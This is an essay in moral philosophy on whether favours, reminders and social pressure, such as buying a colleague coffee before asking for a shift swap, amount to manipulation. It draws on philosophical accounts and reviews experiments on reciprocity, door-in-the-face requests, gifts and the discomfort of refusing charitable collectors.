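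In another version of the case, Ben is calmer. He expects to work beside Ana for two years and knows from experience that she sulks. He decides that a peaceful winter is worth one lost Saturday, and he would decide the same if he had a week to think about it. He is also right about how long she would sulk. He holds no false belief and acts on his better judgment, so on Noggle's account Ana hasn't manipulated him. Yet she has got her Saturday by being unpleasant to refuse, which is the kind of influence the pressure view was meant to explain. The doctor's patient may be like this too, if keeping on good terms with the doctor really is worth more to him than skipping the drug.

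Noggle could answer that calm Ben simply agrees in order to avoid the sulking, and that any complaint should be about the sulking itself. A mugger's victim who hands over his wallet isn't weak-willed either, and we call that coercion, not manipulation. This seems partly right, but a few weeks of sulking is too mild to count as coercion. Calm Ben would therefore be neither coerced nor manipulated, while a weaker-willed Ben who faced the same sulking from Ana would be manipulated. That is hard to accept if "manipulation" is supposed to describe what Ana does. Noggle could also define manipulation by what she attempts, and say that she was trying to make Ben give in against his judgment. But she may have no view about how he comes to agree. Weakness of will probably explains why a lot of pressure succeeds, but not what is wrong with applying it.

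### If every norm makes refusing costly

An obvious objection to the pressure view is that it counts too many acts as manipulative. A social norm hardly exists unless breaking it brings some disapproval, even if only a raised eyebrow. If making someone uncomfortable about refusing were enough for manipulation, every wedding invitation would be manipulative.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that all such discomfort is manipulative. A more careful defender has to say which kinds of discomfort the target can complain about. Dougherty suggests a similar approach to consent, which is to ask which parts of the social environment a person has to accept and which she can object to. He points out that people can hurt each other badly without doing anything wrong, as when someone starts dating the person you have a crush on. Ana is likewise allowed to be disappointed, and Ben has to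 accept seeing it.

One proposed limit depends on who created the discomfort of refusing. Scheming Ana created the sense of debt that makes it hard for Ben to refuse, though she didn't create the norm of politeness. This can't be the whole answer, since kind Ana created the same sense of debt by accident, and people can also exploit discomfort they had no part in creating. It is better to compare the way Ana asked with the way that would have made refusing easiest. If she waits until the manager and three customers are listening, she uses an existing norm but makes refusing harder than it had to be.

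Whether a request puts pressure on someone also depends on whether the person asking leaves the other person a graceful way out, meaning a way to refuse without looking bad or facing consequences later. Dougherty's work on social scripts shows why this doesn't depend only on good intentions. A social script, as he uses the term, is a shared template for how an interaction normally goes, such as ordering in a restaurant. If the script for an encounter has no normal way to stop halfway through, stopping seems rude even when both people are kind. He therefore recommends scripts in which either person can use a safe word to end the encounter, though he thinks other norms would have to change as well.

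A staff noticeboard lets people decline a shift without having to refuse anyone. Ana pins up a note asking for cover, and anyone who doesn't want the shift just doesn't sign. She could also text Ben and leave him a day to answer. But she shouldn't say "no pressure, I'll just have to tell Mum I'm not coming", because that offers him a way out while making it harder to take. The lack of a way out doesn't prove manipulation, since a driver stranded in a car park may have only one person to ask. But a way out is usually easy to provide, so it is a bad sign when someone who could easily offer one deliberately doesn't.

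The last limit is proportion. Lai imagines chaining himself to a colleague's door until she apologises for a curt email. She does owe him an apology, but the pressure is absurdly heavy for the offence. A month of silence over one Saturday is also disproportionate, but a sharp word to someone who backs out of a promised swap is not. What the pressure obtains matters too. Rachel gave up something very important to avoid the trivial penalty of seeming rude for a moment. The more someone stands to give up, the less discomfort it should take to make us doubt that their yes was good enough.

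### What it costs Ben to say no

On this view, whether Ana puts improper pressure on Ben depends mostly on how she asks. Kind Ana doesn't pressure him improperly if she asks in private and takes a no cheerfully, but she does if she corners him in front of the manager, even if she bought the coffee for innocent reasons. The same is true of sociable Ana, who wanted company when she bought it.

Scheming Ana deliberately made it harder for Ben to refuse before she asked him for anything. Kligman and Culver would count that as manipulation, and so would Rudinow if Ana thought Ben couldn't resist. Noggle's answer would depend on whether Ben gives in against his better judgment or decides that keeping the peace is worth giving up a Saturday. Ana doesn't coerce Ben in any of these versions, because he can still say no and go home.

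The reminder does more harm than the coffee. Until Ana mentions the coffee, Ben can say he is busy and leave it at that. Afterwards, a plain no sounds like a judgment of her generosity, so she has taken away his easiest way of refusing. This explains why being open about the coffee can make things worse, which the hidden-influence view couldn't explain. Ana may reply that everyone in the shop gets their shifts covered like this, and that Ben enjoyed his Saturday once he was there.

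## Whether it is wrong when it is customary or good for the target

Ana defends herself in two separate ways. She appeals to custom when she says the whole shop gets its shifts covered this way, and to benefit when she says Ben enjoyed himself. Either defence could be true without the other. A shop's customs may suit everyone except the person who is worst at making excuses, and a trick nobody has played before may do its victim a lot of good.

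The mere fact that a practice is common is a poor defence of it. Noggle began his 1996 paper by remarking that manipulation accounts for much of the wrong that people ordinarily do each other, particularly friends and loved ones. People who would never rob or assault anyone often manipulate others. So anyone who defends Ana by pointing to custom needs to show that the custom does some good, or that the people who live under it have no complaint.

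### Courtship, shyness and borrowed ladders

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation often does some good. She rejects the view that it is wrong because it undermines autonomy, arguing that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. Ana, for example, needs Ben to decide to come in on Saturday. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to tolerate manipulative influences, because she thinks manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by manipulative means, and perhaps have to.

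A man might cook dinner for a woman partly so that she will feel she ought to invite him back, and she might suspect this and be pleased. Few people would enjoy a courtship in which both partners stated their purposes in advance.

Critics can reply that autonomy takes more than having a choice. If Ben wants to spend his Saturdays with his daughter, and the coffee leads him to misjudge what he owes, he still chooses, but he ends up further from his goal. Buss could answer that a misprinted train timetable does the same to a traveller and wrongs nobody, so this kind of loss can't be what makes manipulation wrong. Her critics could better reply that people who would welcome manipulation in romance aren't wronged by it, whereas Ben never agreed to be manipulated into giving up his Saturdays. Buss can accept this, because she claims only that when we ought not to manipulate people, the value of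 autonomy has little to do with the reason.

Shlomo Cohen goes further in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by nonrational means to get a conversation going, and he thinks this kind of thing is so common and does so much good that it is "implausible to view manipulation as bad at its core". Felt obligation can also bring people together. A man who has just moved in might borrow a ladder he doesn't need, because he knows he will have to return it and his neighbour will then have to offer him tea. Both act out of a mild sense of obligation, and they get to know each other as a result.

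On Cohen's account, manipulation is also a matter of degree. An influence counts as more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine, and he lists several features that add to the resemblance:

- the influencer intends to work on the target in this way
- she gets inside the target's head
- she exploits a psychological vulnerability
- the influence isn't transparent
- it has effects the target doesn't want
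- it differs from what people would expect in the situation

Kind Ana has almost none of these features, while scheming Ana has most of them. If it were customary in the shop to give coffee in return for covered shifts, Ben would expect scheming Ana's behaviour, and it would be fairly transparent. But she would still be exploiting his inability to say no, and he would still lose a Saturday he wanted.

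The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that such a broad use of the word leaves out the criticism people usually intend when they call an influence manipulative. Cohen answers that manipulation only seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples. He may be right, but that doesn't tell Ben whether he has a grievance. It only means that Ben can't find out by deciding whether to call Ana manipulative. Unlike Cohen, Dowding and Oprea think manipulation has a strict definition, and they also treat it as a matter of degree. They propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is, and use further criteria to judge its morality.

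### Does Ana infringe any right?

Sophie Gibert's account gives Ana a different defence. In the opening of *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Gibert rejects the standard view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or circumvents the target's practical reasoning. She thinks it is wrong only when it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. On her view, if Ana infringes none of those rights, she doesn't wrong Ben, even if he reasons badly about the coffee.

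*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe until he starts making risky, bad plays. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and nobody thinks she should apologise to him later. In each case, one person makes another reason worse, and Gibert finds nothing wrong with it, not even a wrong that other considerations outweigh.

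Parmer doubts that the cases are as innocent as they look. People often criticise athletes for trash talk, and writers on negotiation disagree about which tactics are fair. He cites one of these writers, Jonathan Cohen, who discusses negotiators who do the other side a small favour so that it will feel indebted when the real bargaining starts. This is very close to what scheming Ana does, and it happens in negotiation, where people are most inclined to excuse it.

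Parmer thinks convention can explain why the tactics are permissible, if they are. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but this doesn't show that there is nothing wrong with knocking people out. A boxer who steps into the ring gives up a complaint he would otherwise have, and people who play games or negotiate may similarly give up the complaint that someone manipulated them. Gibert replies that they would then have to accept every kind of manipulation, yet it is still wrong to dredge up a man's shameful past so that he will negotiate badly. Parmer answers that the man can complain about the violation of his privacy instead, just as someone who lets a guest into his house can still complain if the guest smashes it up.

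Gibert's view also has trouble with a case in which two friends, Molly and Sue, both like Tom. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude he has no chance. Gibert says this infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to grant people that right while denying them a right not to be manipulated. He adds that people constantly complain about manipulation itself, so Gibert needs to explain why they are all mistaken.

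A right not to be misled would at least cover scheming Ana when she passes off her coffee as friendliness. It doesn't cover the reminder, which misleads nobody about the coffee. Gibert could accept this and say that the reminder is graceless but doesn't wrong Ben. That isn't absurd, since a lot of bad behaviour between colleagues infringes nobody's rights. But if Parmer is right about conventions, the appeal to custom works only when the target knows the custom, as boxers know that they are boxing. It fails if Ben only started at the shop on Monday and nobody has told him that accepting a coffee there means he'll be expected to take a shift.

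### What the relationship allows

Greenspan thinks manipulation has elements of both coercion and deception but doesn't fit neatly into either category. She gives the example of a psychology class that trained its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by controlling how it responded to him. The class was in effect threatening to withdraw its attention, but the threat worked because he didn't know the students were only pretending to be bored. If he had known, he could have ignored it. Ana's coffee can work in both ways, because Ben dreads an awkward afternoon and doesn't realise that Ana planned it.

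The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that some manipulation, such as peer pressure, needn't involve any false belief. Greenspan allows for such cases, accepting that people can know all they need to know and still have a complaint. She says she aims to find out what is wrong with manipulation when something is, not to define it.

She answers that a manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, as companies do when they fix prices. He takes more than his share of power over the other person's choice. The complaint weakens if the other person has given him a special role, such as that of a friend whom we expect to cheer us up or a teacher whom we expect to make a subject exciting. It also weakens if the terms were already unfair. An employee whose boss never accepts her ideas may do nothing wrong by letting him think one of them was his.

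Greenspan also describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a kindness, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse. His staff may see exactly what he is doing, but they have to treat him as a benefactor, so they can't argue about what he is really giving them. Favours between colleagues easily become like this, because people rarely say what a favour is for.

To see how much the relationship matters, suppose someone gives you a lift home in the rain and a week later asks you to buy a £40 ticket to a charity dinner. You don't want to go, but the lift makes it hard to say so.

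If she is an old friend, the two of you have probably been selling each other raffle tickets for years. You can tell her you are broke this month, and she won't think much about it. Even if she thought of the lift she gave you when she chose whom to ask, you know that the two of you count on past favours this way, and you have done it yourself.

A car salesman who drove you home after a test drive has no such history with you. But everyone expects salesmen to be charming, and customers can enjoy the charm without buying anything. You can refuse and never see him again. He treats you worse if he spent the drive persuading you that he is now a friend, because he is then appealing to a friendship he made up.

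The same request is most troubling from your doctor. You will need her again, and you can't be sure that refusing won't change how she treats you, even if she would be horrified by the thought. Her role gives her authority over only some subjects. She may press you harder to stop smoking than a salesman may press you to buy a car, but her position doesn't entitle her to sell you dinner tickets.

Custom helps set these terms but doesn't guarantee that they are fair. Greenspan notes that in some faculty meetings, everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot. Nobody hides or plans anything, and the practice may be justified because it produces agreement, but it makes dissent harder for most people. The same may be true of Ana's shop. If shy people there end up working most of the Saturdays, part of their complaint is that things have always worked this way.

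### If the target is better off

Manipulation often harms people, and the harm makes it worse. But if harm to the target were the only thing wrong with it, successfully manipulating someone for her own good would be unobjectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia says few if any philosophers defend this view. It tests other explanations of why manipulation is wrong on a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away.

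The encyclopedia doesn't specify Irving's method, so suppose he uses felt obligation. He tells Tonya that after all the nights she has slept on his sofa, she owes it to him not to throw it all away. She doesn't owe him this, but she feels that she does, and she stays. Most people would be glad he said it. Many would also think it would have been better if he could have kept her safe without making her feel indebted to him.

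This second thought is awkward for people who hold that manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Irving is helping Tonya carry out her own decision. They can insist that he does nothing wrong. Or they can say that he undermines her autonomy for an evening but strengthens it in the long run, which would explain why there is something to regret in what he does even though he is right to do it. This seems to describe the case well, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks it is wrong to interfere with a person's autonomy even to give her more of it.

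Renzo holds that manipulators use another person's capacity to act on reasons for their own ends. This seems not to fit Irving, whose end is Tonya's safety. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Renzo replies that if I manipulate you for your own good, I am "still imposing my end on you". My end is to make sure that you reach your goal, whether or not you choose to pursue it. I care about your happiness, but I don't treat you as free to decide what to do about it.

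This might condemn too much. A friend who argues with Tonya all night also wants to make sure she stays away, and nobody would say that the friend uses her as a means. Renzo can answer that the friend gives Tonya reasons and lets her weigh them, while Irving interferes with the weighing. That is a good answer, but it means that the fault lies mainly in how Irving gets Tonya to stay, and less in the end being his.

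The objection is weaker still if Tonya gave him permission. Suppose that on the day she left, she asked Irving to use any guilt he could think of if she ever talked about going back. Greenspan compares such arrangements to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song, and imagines a disloyal crew using the opportunity to mutiny. Tonya's permission likewise covers keeping her away from her partner, but not keeping her on the sofa because Irving has fallen in love with her.

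Irving also has a practical reason to be careful. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. One is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The other concerns welfare. Manipulators replace the choice of the person whose life is at stake, who probably knows most about it, with the choice of an outsider who probably knows less. Irving may not know what her partner has threatened to do, or where her children are tonight. This argument doesn't apply if he does know better, so it gives him a reason to find out more before acting, but not a reason never to act.

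### Letters about the neighbours

Public bodies and campaigners also use felt obligation for good ends. An electricity company may write to tell households that they use more power than most of their neighbours, and a campaign group may write to tell people before an election that their neighbours will learn whether they voted. Both letters rely on readers' concern for what others do or think, and the senders may sincerely intend to serve the public good. How well such letters work is a separate question from whether anyone should send them.

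In *Social Nudges* (2015), Michiru Nagatsu defends interventions that encourage cooperation in this way, arguing that they can influence people while respecting their capacity to reason. The electricity letter is a fairly good example. The neighbours' usage is evidence of how much electricity a similar household could manage with, and many people are willing to do their share only if others are doing theirs. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation is influence that fails to respect the capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The letter seems to respect that capacity, since a householder can reread it, check the figures against the bill and throw it away.

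Defenders sometimes add that people influence each other's habits anyway, so deliberate influence can't be any worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar argument with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a campaign group isn't entitled to organise gossip just because neighbours already gossip.

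A letter can also mislead through its selection of facts. If the company compares every household with the thriftiest tenth of the street, each figure may be true and most readers will still feel guiltier than they should. Cristina Bicchieri and Eugen Dimant warn in *Nudging with Care* (2019) that messages based on social norms can backfire unless they are designed carefully. A well-meaning sender who hasn't checked for this is still taking a risk with other people's behaviour.

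The voting letter is harder to defend than the electricity letter, which only gives readers information about other people. The group behind the voting letter says it will tell other people whether the reader voted, which makes the letter more like a threat. Benefit to the target is also a weak defence, because one more vote rarely does much for the person who casts it. A better defence is that citizens really owe it to each other to vote, so the letter reminds them of a genuine duty. Even so, shame in front of the whole street is a heavy penalty for missing one election, and it will also fall on people who couldn't vote, such as someone who was in hospital on polling day.

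Greenspan discusses an advertisement that tells readers they can help a child or turn the page, and asks what would happen if it could pick out one particular reader. A general appeal to conscience lets everyone decline in private, unlike a letter that names you and your neighbours. I doubt many people who approve of the advertisement would feel the same about the letter. Cass Sunstein, whose book *Manipulation* (2025) covers social pressure, proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

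### Four facts about benefit

When Ana says that it was good for Ben, she could mean that he benefited from working on Saturday, that she intended him to benefit, that he would have agreed to her methods beforehand, or that he approves of them now. Often only some of these are true. A scheme may help its target by luck or go badly despite good intentions, and people may approve afterwards of something they would have refused at the time.

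| What is true of Ben | Who gives it weight | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| He benefits | Anyone who explains the wrong by harm | The benefit may be luck |
| Ana meant him to benefit | Baron, who looks at the manipulator's character | Ana may be wrong about what is good for him |
| He would have agreed beforehand | Greenspan, and some defenders of autonomy | Ana could have asked him |
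| He approves afterwards | Greenspan, tentatively | He may approve of the result and not the method |

On Renzo's argument, neither meaning to help nor succeeding is an excuse, since Irving does both with Tonya. On Gibert's view, a benefit doesn't cancel a right, though Ben could waive one by actually agreeing. People can also gain from an arrangement in which someone uses them, as Liao's guests do if they enjoy the party more than they mind the cleaning.

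The third fact is easy to overrate, because a person who would have agreed still hasn't done so. A surgeon may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, since she can't ask him. In a similar example from Greenspan, you try to cheer up a melancholy friend by steering the conversation towards the good things in his life, and explaining the plan first would probably ruin it. Ana has no such excuse, because she saw Ben every morning for a week and could have asked him.

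The target's later approval counts for something, particularly if it extends to the method. Greenspan suggests that it may be enough if the target can laugh it off. Her example is Tom Sawyer, who pretends to love whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. If they found out and laughed, it would be priggish to insist that he had wronged them. But Ben might say that he was glad he came in and wished Ana had simply asked. He could consistently thank her for the Saturday while objecting to the coffee.

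### What a good Saturday changes

Kind Ana hardly needs to defend her request as customary or good for Ben. If she asks him openly and tells him that Saturdays are more fun than he thinks, she is giving him a reason to come in.

Custom excuses sociable Ana the most. If everyone in the shop, including Ben, gives and collects favours in this way, she is relying on a practice that he knows and uses. Cohen would find little manipulation in that, and Greenspan little unfairness. But if Ben is new, or always ends up being the one returning favours, the custom does not excuse using his sense of debt to get a whole day's work from him.

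Both defences help scheming Ana less. The custom may excuse her if Ben does the same thing, much as Parmer's boxers excuse each other. She did Ben less harm because his Saturday was good, but she can't take credit for that, since she wanted her own day off and never thought about his. Whether the reminder is wrong also depends on the custom. It is only bookkeeping among people who openly keep track of favours, but not if Ben thought the coffee was a present.

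In the last version of the case, Ana schemes for Ben's sake. She thinks he is lonely, and the Saturday staff always go for pizza after work, so she buys him coffee until he feels unable to refuse the Saturday shift. Renzo would say that she still imposes her end on him. Greenspan would want to know whether they are close enough for her to take charge of his social life. Her motive makes the scheme much easier to forgive, but she could have tried to help him without it by inviting him for pizza.

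In all these versions Ana assumes that Ben came in because of the coffee. He might have said yes to anyone who asked.

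## What experiments show about favours, requests and refusal

An experimenter can do some people a favour and not others, ask everyone for the same thing, and compare how many in each group agree. The comparison shows how much a favour changes the rate of agreement on average. It doesn't show which of the people who agreed would have agreed anyway, so we can't learn from it whether the coffee changed Ben's answer.

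### The favour or the person

A favour might work because it makes people like whoever did it. Ben would then be helping someone he has grown fond of, and indebtedness would have little to do with it. Dennis Regan tried to separate liking from indebtedness in a 1971 experiment. Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), by psychology students at the University of Warwick, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 81 men at Stanford University. Each thought he was rating paintings alongside another student, who was really working for Regan.

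Before they started, this second student answered a ringing phone either politely or rudely, so that the participant would like or dislike him. During a break he left the room and came back either with two bottles of Coke, one for the participant, or with nothing. In a third condition the experimenter gave both men a Coke. The second student then asked the participant to buy raffle tickets to help build a gym at his old school.

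Men who got a Coke from the ticket seller bought 1.73 tickets on average, compared with 1.08 for those who got one from the experimenter and 0.92 for those who got nothing. A Coke from the seller therefore added about four fifths of a ticket, and one from the experimenter added about a sixth. Participants also bought somewhat more tickets when the seller had been polite than when he had been rude, but the difference was not statistically significant.

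This is decent evidence that felt obligation is separate from a good mood or from liking the giver. But the effect was small. Men who were given a Coke bought, on average, less than one extra ticket each, and buying a raffle ticket is a much smaller favour than giving up a Saturday. The Warwick students also credit a free glass of champagne with the raffle sales at their polo club's charity ball, but every guest got the champagne, so there are no sales without it to compare.

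Later work gives liking a larger role. Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003) tested both explanations on 73 female students in *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation on the Relationship between Favors and Compliance*. Shaw's master's thesis, *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (2008), reports their conclusion that liking mattered more. Shaw objects that neither they nor Regan controlled liking and obligation independently, which her thesis tries to do.

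In her experiments, a student arrives for a study and finds someone shelving books, who says the study has moved and walks the student to the new room. On the way, the guide asks for help with the books afterwards. To increase the student's sense of debt, the guide complains about showing people the way all day and getting no work done. To reduce it, the guide says the walk was a welcome break. This resembles Ana's reminder, because the favour stays the same and only the guide's description of it changes. To change how much the student likes the guide, the guide bumps into someone at the door and either apologises or swears at them.

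Shaw concludes that if people dislike the person who did the favour, no amount of obligation will make them comply. Her samples are too small to support so strong a claim. Her first two experiments each divided 60 students among three conditions. In the first, the three rates of helping did not differ significantly overall, although the apologetic guide got more help than one who said nothing. Some students also seem to have laughed at the swearing, so it may not have made them dislike the guide much.

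People don't always reciprocate help. In 2006 Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno reported that people who received help were more willing to help in return, and that gratitude explained why. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, an attempt to repeat and extend their first study, did not find that receiving help increased reciprocal behaviour. Neither gratitude nor indebtedness predicted what people did. The claim that a favour reliably produces compliance therefore goes too far.

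It also matters whether people repay favours only to avoid looking bad. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) did a small favour for some of 166 undergraduates and then made a request. Some students expected the person who had done the favour to learn how they responded, and others did not. The favour increased compliance even in private. This fits the idea that people have internalised the norm of reciprocity, and it is a problem for any account that locates the pressure only in what the other person might think or do. Ben could feel he owed Ana a Saturday even if he could refuse her anonymously.

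### A concession that costs nothing

People can also create a sense of debt without giving anything. Suppose Ana asks Ben to take all her Saturdays until Christmas, and he says no. She says she understands and asks him to take just this Saturday instead. She seems to have given way, so he feels he should too. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, because refusing the first request is like shutting a door in someone's face.

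Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested whether people are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. They asked one group of students at Arizona State University to volunteer with young offenders for two hours a week for two years. When the students refused, they were asked to take a group of young offenders to the zoo once, and half agreed. Only 17% agreed when asked only about the zoo, and 25% agreed when the experimenter described the two-year job without asking them to do it, then asked about the zoo. There were 72 students across the three groups. The difference between 50% and 25% suggests that refusing the larger request matters, beyond making the zoo trip look small by comparison.

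With about 24 students in each group, these percentages could easily have been due to chance. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), approaching 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Compliance was about as high as in Arizona, and people again agreed more often after turning down the extreme request. Others first heard a request about as small as the zoo trip, and they agreed less often than those who had turned down the extreme one, so hearing two requests doesn't explain the effect by itself. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow warns readers that salespeople who open with an extreme request are using sound science to manipulate them.

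On Noggle's account, Ben has a good case for calling it manipulation. The second request feels like a concession only because the target thinks the first one was serious. If Ana never wanted all the Saturdays until Christmas, Ben is reciprocating a sacrifice she didn't make. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrate the trick with the comic-strip couple Blondie and Dagwood. Blondie asks to keep a new hat, dress and shoes, and when Dagwood refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which was all she wanted. But someone who sincerely asks for a lot and then settles for less misleads nobody. The experiments can't distinguish sincere from insincere requests, because the target hears the same words in both cases.

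Researchers still disagree about why the technique works. Genschow and colleagues think their result supports the reciprocal concessions explanation. Murray Millar found in 2002 that the technique worked only when the experimenter made people feel guilty about refusing the first request and then told them the second would help just as much, which suggests that people agree to relieve their guilt. In a study by Kyle Tusing and James Dillard, people judged such exchanges to be more like helping than bargaining. The explanation affects the moral verdict. If Ben agrees because he thinks Ana has met him halfway, he is mistaken about what she did, but he may not be mistaken about anything if he agrees because he feels bad about having refused someone who needs help.

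People may not do what they agree to do. Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012) reports research at the University at Buffalo in which the technique significantly increased how often people said yes, but not how often they followed through. However, the technique did get people to hand over money in a 2006 experiment by Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen. A woman in a restaurant, whose companion had left without paying, asked a nearby customer to cover the whole bill and, when the customer refused, asked for part of it. She was more successful than a woman who asked only for part.

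In another of Guéguen's experiments, waitresses offered dessert and, when customers declined, offered tea or coffee instead. Customers bought more hot drinks if the waitress made the second offer at once, but not if she waited three minutes. Whatever made it hard to refuse twice seems to have worn off by then. This supports the earlier suggestion that Ana should text Ben and let him answer the next day.

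In another study, Michael Patch and colleagues asked people to fill in a questionnaire, and told some of them that the request was awkward and that they should say if even this seemed inappropriate between strangers. Those people agreed more often. Although the wording seems to invite refusal, anyone who refuses after hearing it has to tell a stranger that she has behaved inappropriately, and most people would rather fill in the questionnaire than do that.

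### When people see what the favour is for

If Seneca and Berger are right, Ben owes no gratitude for coffee that Ana bought purely to get something out of him. Experiments can test whether he stops *feeling* indebted once he sees her motive. In 2006 Jo-Ann Tsang found that people were more grateful to helpers with kind motives than to selfish ones, but felt about equally indebted to both. Chan, Lim and colleagues repeated two of her studies with 759 American students recruited online (*Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, 2025).

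Chan and colleagues report two studies of how gratitude and indebtedness vary with a helper's motive. In the first, participants recalled and described a valuable favour from someone whose motives were either kind or selfish. In the second, they read about a favour and were told that the helper's motive was kind, told that it was selfish, or left to guess. The motive accounted for about 33% of the variation in gratitude ratings in the first study and 16% in the second. It accounted for almost none of the variation in indebtedness ratings in the first study and about 1% in the second.

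The more participants thought the helper expected something back, the less grateful and the more indebted they also felt, though neither correlation was strong. So a gift that seems to be given in the hope of a return may earn less gratitude but still make the recipient feel obliged to repay it.

This finding counts against the view that seeing through a scheme frees people from its influence. Ben might correctly conclude that Ana never meant to be kind, lose all his gratitude, and still feel that he owes her. The finding also supports the philosophers who separate gratitude from debt, because ordinary people seem to separate them too. But it can't show that Ben *does* owe her anything. People may still feel indebted to schemers because they are right that favours should be returned, or because their feelings are slow to adjust to what they have learned.

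The ratings also concern favours that people remembered or imagined, and they conflict with the findings of other studies. Chan and colleagues cite 2022 research by Welsh and colleagues in which people felt less indebted when the helper's motives were self-interested. In *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity* (2015), Peter Belmi and Jeffrey Pfeffer reported that people felt less obliged to return a favour in an organisational setting than in a comparable personal one. They attributed this partly to what people at work assume about why others do them favours, and partly to a more calculating frame of mind. Ben may therefore feel less indebted to Ana as a colleague than he would to a neighbour who bought him the same five coffees.

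Choices people make with money at stake are better evidence. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) had participants, 740 of them according to the American Economic Association, choose between two products on behalf of a client. One of the producers could give the participant a small gift. The gift did not indicate which product was better, and the participant would have no future dealings with the producer, so participants lacked the usual selfish reasons for returning a favour.

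The gifts strongly influenced participants' choices. Participants favoured the producer who gave the gift even though they fully understood that the producer wanted to influence them. In the earlier working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt add that the effect was especially strong when a third party bore the cost. They also found that participants reacted strongly against a producer who could have given a gift but didn't. This should worry anyone who defends favours by appealing to custom, because once people expect a present, withholding it looks like an insult and everyone has to keep giving.

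The result counts heavily against the claim that influence has to be hidden to work. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that the influence is still partly hidden, because a participant can know what a gift is for without knowing how much it is moving her, just as a driver can know that wine affects judgment and still think he is fine. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but the reply uses "hidden" very broadly, since on that reading few people would ever be fully aware of any influence on them.

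The test of open statement, which asks whether a plan could still work if the target knew about it, also looks too lenient. Giving a buyer a pen in the hope that she will favour your product passes easily, because she favours you even though she knows what the pen is for. Malmendier and Schmidt found that neither disclosing gifts nor limiting their size did much to reduce their effect. Failing the test may still be a bad sign, but passing it doesn't show that a gift isn't manipulative.

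The case of Ana and Ben has nobody in the client's position. If Ben gives up his own Saturday in return for the coffee, he bears the loss. If he is the assistant manager and gives Ana the best shifts instead, their colleagues lose out. The colleagues can complain that Ben had a duty to be fair and that Ana got him to neglect it, but not that they were manipulated themselves, because nobody influenced them. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that gifts at a third party's expense are "something we have to worry about". This seems right whether or not Ben has a complaint of his own.

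### What it costs to be asked

Economists have tried to measure whether people are worse off when someone asks them for something they find hard to refuse. This is difficult because a person who gives ten dollars at the door may enjoy giving it or may only want the visitor to leave, and the charity's accounts show the same ten dollars either way. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier found a way to distinguish these motives in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012).

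In one experiment, collectors went door to door in towns around Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob saying when the collector would call, and some of those flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick. People who like giving should respond to the warning by staying in, while those who dislike saying no should go out or ignore the bell.

The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%. When it included the opt-out box, donations fell by between 28% and 42%, and the lost donations were mostly under $10. Many small donors seem to have been giving to avoid an awkward moment, and stopped when they could avoid it without giving.

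To put a dollar value on that moment, the economists ran a second experiment in which flyers announced a short survey and offered different amounts of money for answering it. If a few extra dollars bring a certain number of people to the door, a flyer that keeps the same number away must announce something people dislike about as much as they like the extra money. The survey also interrupts people's evenings, which helps separate the nuisance of a visitor from the discomfort of refusing one.

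They then fitted a model in which each household gets some satisfaction from giving and feels social discomfort at giving nothing, which shrinks as the gift approaches $10. The estimated discomfort of saying no was equivalent to losing $3.80 for a local charity and $1.40 for one in another state. On average, the discomfort of facing the collector outweighed the satisfaction of giving, so the campaigns made potential donors worse off.

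A critic could object that the model has to assume people answer or avoid the door only for the reasons it includes. Its dollar figures also may not fully capture the guilt someone may feel about hiding from a collector. The fall in donations is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any model.

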